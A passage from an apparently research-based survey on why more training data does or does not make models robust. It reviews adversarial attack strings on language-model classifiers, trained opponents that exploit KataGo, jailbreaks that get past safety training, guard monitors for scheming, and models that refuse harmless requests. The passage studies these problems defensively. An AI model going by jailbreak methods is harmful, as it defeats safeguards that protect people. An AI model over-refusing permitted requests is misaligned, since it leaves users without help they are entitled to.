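Concentration of measure and computational hardness are the most direct alternatives to data scarcity as explanations for fragility. If either were the main cause, training on more data would not help much, whether the training was ordinary or adversarial. The gains from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 are good evidence that neither has been the main obstacle so far.

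Linearity and the geometry of the spheres can explain fragility alongside scarce data. Too few examples can leave a model with errors, and either mechanism can then allow an attacker to trigger those errors with small changes to the input.

The fragile-feature and superposition explanations conflict with the claim that ordinary training on more data removes fragility, because more data can make a network more likely to use a fragile feature and does not add dimensions to a layer. Both explanations are compatible with adversarial training needing more data. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network which has to ignore fragile features gets less usable information from each image, so it needs more images to generalise. This fits Carmon and colleagues' experiments, in which extra photographs helped adversarial training but not ordinary training.

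## Do more examples close the gaps in language models and game-playing systems?

Adversarial training makes language models and Go programs much better at resisting the attacks they trained on, but protects them less reliably against new ones. Most of the image experiments allowed the attacker to make only small changes to an image. Someone attacking a language model can usually write anything, and an opponent in Go can make any legal move, so an attacker can reach far more inputs that training didn't cover.

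### What coverage means for text and board positions

If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who may only add ten tokens to an email can choose from about $10^{47}$ strings. Under-trained tokens account for a few of the gaps, but most gaps are unusual combinations of ordinary tokens. No dataset can include every string, so it covers new text only if the model treats that text like the training examples it resembles.

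*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that language models trained to refuse harmful requests also start refusing harmless phrases that appeared in those requests. When the researchers reworded these phrases to be less and less like the training requests, the models refused them less often. The effect of a training example therefore fades with distance, as in the coverage argument for images, though distance here depends on wording and meaning.

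A Go board has 361 points, each of which is black, white or empty, so there are up to $10^{172}$ positions. Go programs learn mainly from games between two copies of the same program. A kind of position that neither copy steers towards stays rare in the training data, however many games they play.

### Language models of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between them reflect size, not the amount of data.

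The researchers trained the models as classifiers, using 20,000 examples per task. Four tasks used natural text: spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. The other two were simple comparisons, such as checking whether two passwords match. The attacks added a short string to the text.

Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the task of judging which of two words was longer.

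In a seventh task, refusing harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already been through safety training, and larger models learn from it more efficiently. They could not test this directly because they did not do that training themselves.

### Adversarial training on text

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the normal data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on normal texts usually stayed the same or improved.

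Five rounds produce only 1,000 attacked texts, a tiny number compared with $10^{47}$ possible strings. The models must therefore have learned something that applies to many strings they never saw. It probably isn't a general understanding that the added text is irrelevant, because the protection depended on where the string appeared. The researchers trained the models on strings at the end of the text and then tested other positions:

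- When the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection. Small models improved more slowly or stopped improving.
- When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, whatever its size. This test was expensive, so the researchers ran it only once per model.

Training against a strong attack also made models more resistant to a weaker one they had not trained on. Training on the weaker attack, random strings, helped much less against the strong one. It reduced the strong attack's success rate from over 95% to under 75% for small models, and large models gained even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn simple ways to spot odd text, while large models need harder examples to improve further.

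Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Computation per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest Pythia classifier uses about 1,500 times as much per example as the smallest. Larger models did not gain proportionally more from the training, and those that started out more robust remained more robust afterwards.

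### Attack and defence budgets

Howe and colleagues found that attack success grew smoothly with the computation $\kappa$ spent on an attack, and they described the success rate $\rho$ with

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b\,\kappa^a.$$

If $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, ten times the computation raises its success rate to about 9%, and a hundred times raises it to about 50%. Adversarial training lowers the success rate for a given amount of computation, but the rate still rises as the attacker uses more. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of Pythia's pre-training computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of training.

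The researchers then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains longer. For every model size they studied, doubling the defender's computation meant the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a hundred times as much adversarial training would mean the attacker needed only ten times as much computation. The ratio was worse for the defender against a new kind of attack.

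Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if this trend continues, but that extrapolates beyond the models they tested. The defender also trains the model only once, while the attacker has to spend compute on every text. Even if one attack uses a small fraction of the training compute, repeating it millions of times can require more compute than the attacker has.

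### Go programs and newly trained opponents

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2023, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. It exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, which people can easily learn to handle.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo. The first, which KataGo's developer had already added, starts some training games from hand-built positions that contain the weakness. The second was nine rounds of training an opponent to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat that opponent. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process the board.

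The first two defences worked against the original opponent, and the nine-round program also beat nearly all the earlier opponents from its training. The researchers then trained new opponents against a fixed copy of each program. Programs can also search ahead before they move. The table gives the number of search steps per move, and KataGo is already superhuman with 64.

| Defended program | New opponent | Search steps per move | Opponent's win rate |
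|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-built positions | Uses a different weakness | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-built positions | Uses a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on positions from both opponents above | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Continues from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
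| Program after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted from the original opponent | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched further ahead. But successful opponents often took little computation to train. The one that won 91% of its games took 6% as much as the KataGo version it beat, and the separately trained opponent in the fifth row took less than 5%.

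The first three rows show the problem with adding examples of one kind of position at a time. KataGo's developer added positions from two successful opponents to the training data, and another opponent then won with a ring of a different size and shape. Nearly all the reliable attacks in these experiments used rings. People see these rings as only slightly different and about equally hard to handle, but the programs' defence against one ring did not carry over to the next.

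More adversarial games did not solve this. The share of KataGo's training games that used the hand-built positions was 0.08% at first and rose to a few tenths of a percent. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of games were against an adversarial opponent, over 200 times KataGo's initial share. The programs and opponents differ too much for a controlled comparison, but both programs remained vulnerable to new rings.

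It was harder to get varied examples than to get many of them. Defending against a known opponent took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and they suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation.

They also suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that only plays against its equal may never explore positions that would expose a mistake both sides share. Convolutional networks are not the cause, since the vision transformer had the same weakness. If self-play is to blame, training against a varied population of opponents might help more than adding games of the same kind.

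### Where safety training stops

Safety training may leave a similar gap in language models. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposes that pre-training covers many more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can follow a request in an unusual form even though it never learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

Here, pre-training has covered the input well enough for the model to answer competently, but the model hasn't learned to refuse. This differs from a network responding arbitrarily where it has no data. More pre-training could therefore widen the gap between what the model can answer and what it has learned to refuse, unless safety training expands to match.

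Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either a smaller or a larger safety dataset. The smaller had 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000. Even with the smaller set, the model learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Both models did poorly on four kinds of attack absent from training, although the larger set improved results, particularly on two of them. Both parts of the dataset grew, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding harmful examples.

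They explain the pattern with a standard bound from learning theory:

$$\text{error on unseen kinds} \;\le\; \text{error on familiar kinds} + d + \lambda.$$

$d$ measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request, and λ is the error that no model of this type can avoid. More familiar examples reduce the first term. They reduce $d$ only if the model also learns to represent disguised harmful requests the way it represents plain ones. In the refusal-trained model, the representations of unseen attacks were instead mixed in with those of harmless requests.

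Wang and colleagues argue that the model already has the knowledge needed to refuse. When they sampled up to 128 answers per attack and judged only the best, attack success fell by an average of 60%. This test is lenient and shows only that refusal is possible, because a model that refuses 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries.

### More examples of the same kinds

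Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of the quantity of training examples from that of their variety, in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request, making the safe answer more likely. They then tested the models on topics and styles of attack left out of training.

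Attack success fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. In three of the models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, while the smallest Qwen model kept improving steadily. The researchers also varied the number of topics from one to six and attack styles from one to twelve. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect.

This is evidence against the idea that variety is all that matters, but the experiment has limitations:

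- Training the small models took about 8 minutes with the smallest dataset and 1.6 hours with the largest, so the effect of more examples includes the effect of longer training. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives the same warning about its own comparison of training sets with 100 to 63,094 pairs.
- The full collection has 61,830 entries but only 2,949 different underlying requests, since most entries repeat a request in another attack style.
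- One of the held-out styles belongs to the same family as two of the training styles, so it was not completely unfamiliar.

Other experiments suggest that careful selection can make most of a large safety dataset unnecessary. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples worked about as well as the full 40,000, which had reduced attack success to between 1% and 2.5%. When another language model judged which examples to keep, it took 5,616 examples to get similar results. For models that route each input through a few specialised parts, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that a quarter to a half of the available attack examples were usually enough.

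### Different examples, same number

Holding the number of examples fixed gives a cleaner test of variety. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse. They trained versions of it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples each. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in some versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in others.

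The narrowly trained versions became safer across a general benchmark, including on categories the researchers had filtered out of their training data, so refusal can spread from one subject to others. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out a general character the model had already learned in pre-training. How well refusal spread depended on which ethical principles guided the example answers.

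Robustness may spread more easily to a new subject than to a new form of request. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that robustness differed fairly little between topics and much more between attack styles. That fits Wang and colleagues' results and the hypothesis in *Jailbroken*, but it doesn't prove that adding more forms of request to the training set would solve the problem.

In two other experiments, the choice of examples mattered at a fixed number:

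- *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) added 150 safety examples while fine-tuning a model for other purposes. Random examples reduced a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48, and examples chosen to span categories and contain clear refusals reduced it to 1.19. The selection changed two things at once, so variety may explain only part of the difference.
- *STAR-1* (2025) compared sets of 1,000 examples with different quality ratings. One model's average safety score was 90.3 after training on highly rated examples and 76.0 after training on those with medium ratings.

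More varied training data has not consistently helped guard models, which check another model's behaviour for failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared one guard trained on many kinds of failure with a combination of guards each trained on fewer kinds. The more varied training reliably improved detection of scheming, but for some other unseen failures it made no difference or made detection worse.

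The answers in the training data may also need more variety. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that models learn refusal as a special case, because the refusals they train on are short, formulaic and nearly independent of the request. A model trained to give the same apology to thousands of different requests may learn little about why it should refuse. Wang and colleagues instead trained their model to reason about each request before answering, and report much better results on unseen attacks.

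### Too many refusals

A model can look safer because it refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expanded their training set to 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of the harmless requests in one test and 70% in a harder one. The larger Llama model was the safest of the four models and the most prone to unnecessary refusals. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

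The balance of the training data explains some of this. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that raising the number of harmful starting requests from 50 to 465, without adding general examples, nearly doubled a Brazilian Portuguese model's unnecessary refusals. The share of general examples had fallen from about 49% to 10.6%, and restoring it fixed most of the problem. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, until the researchers added more examples of good answers to such requests.
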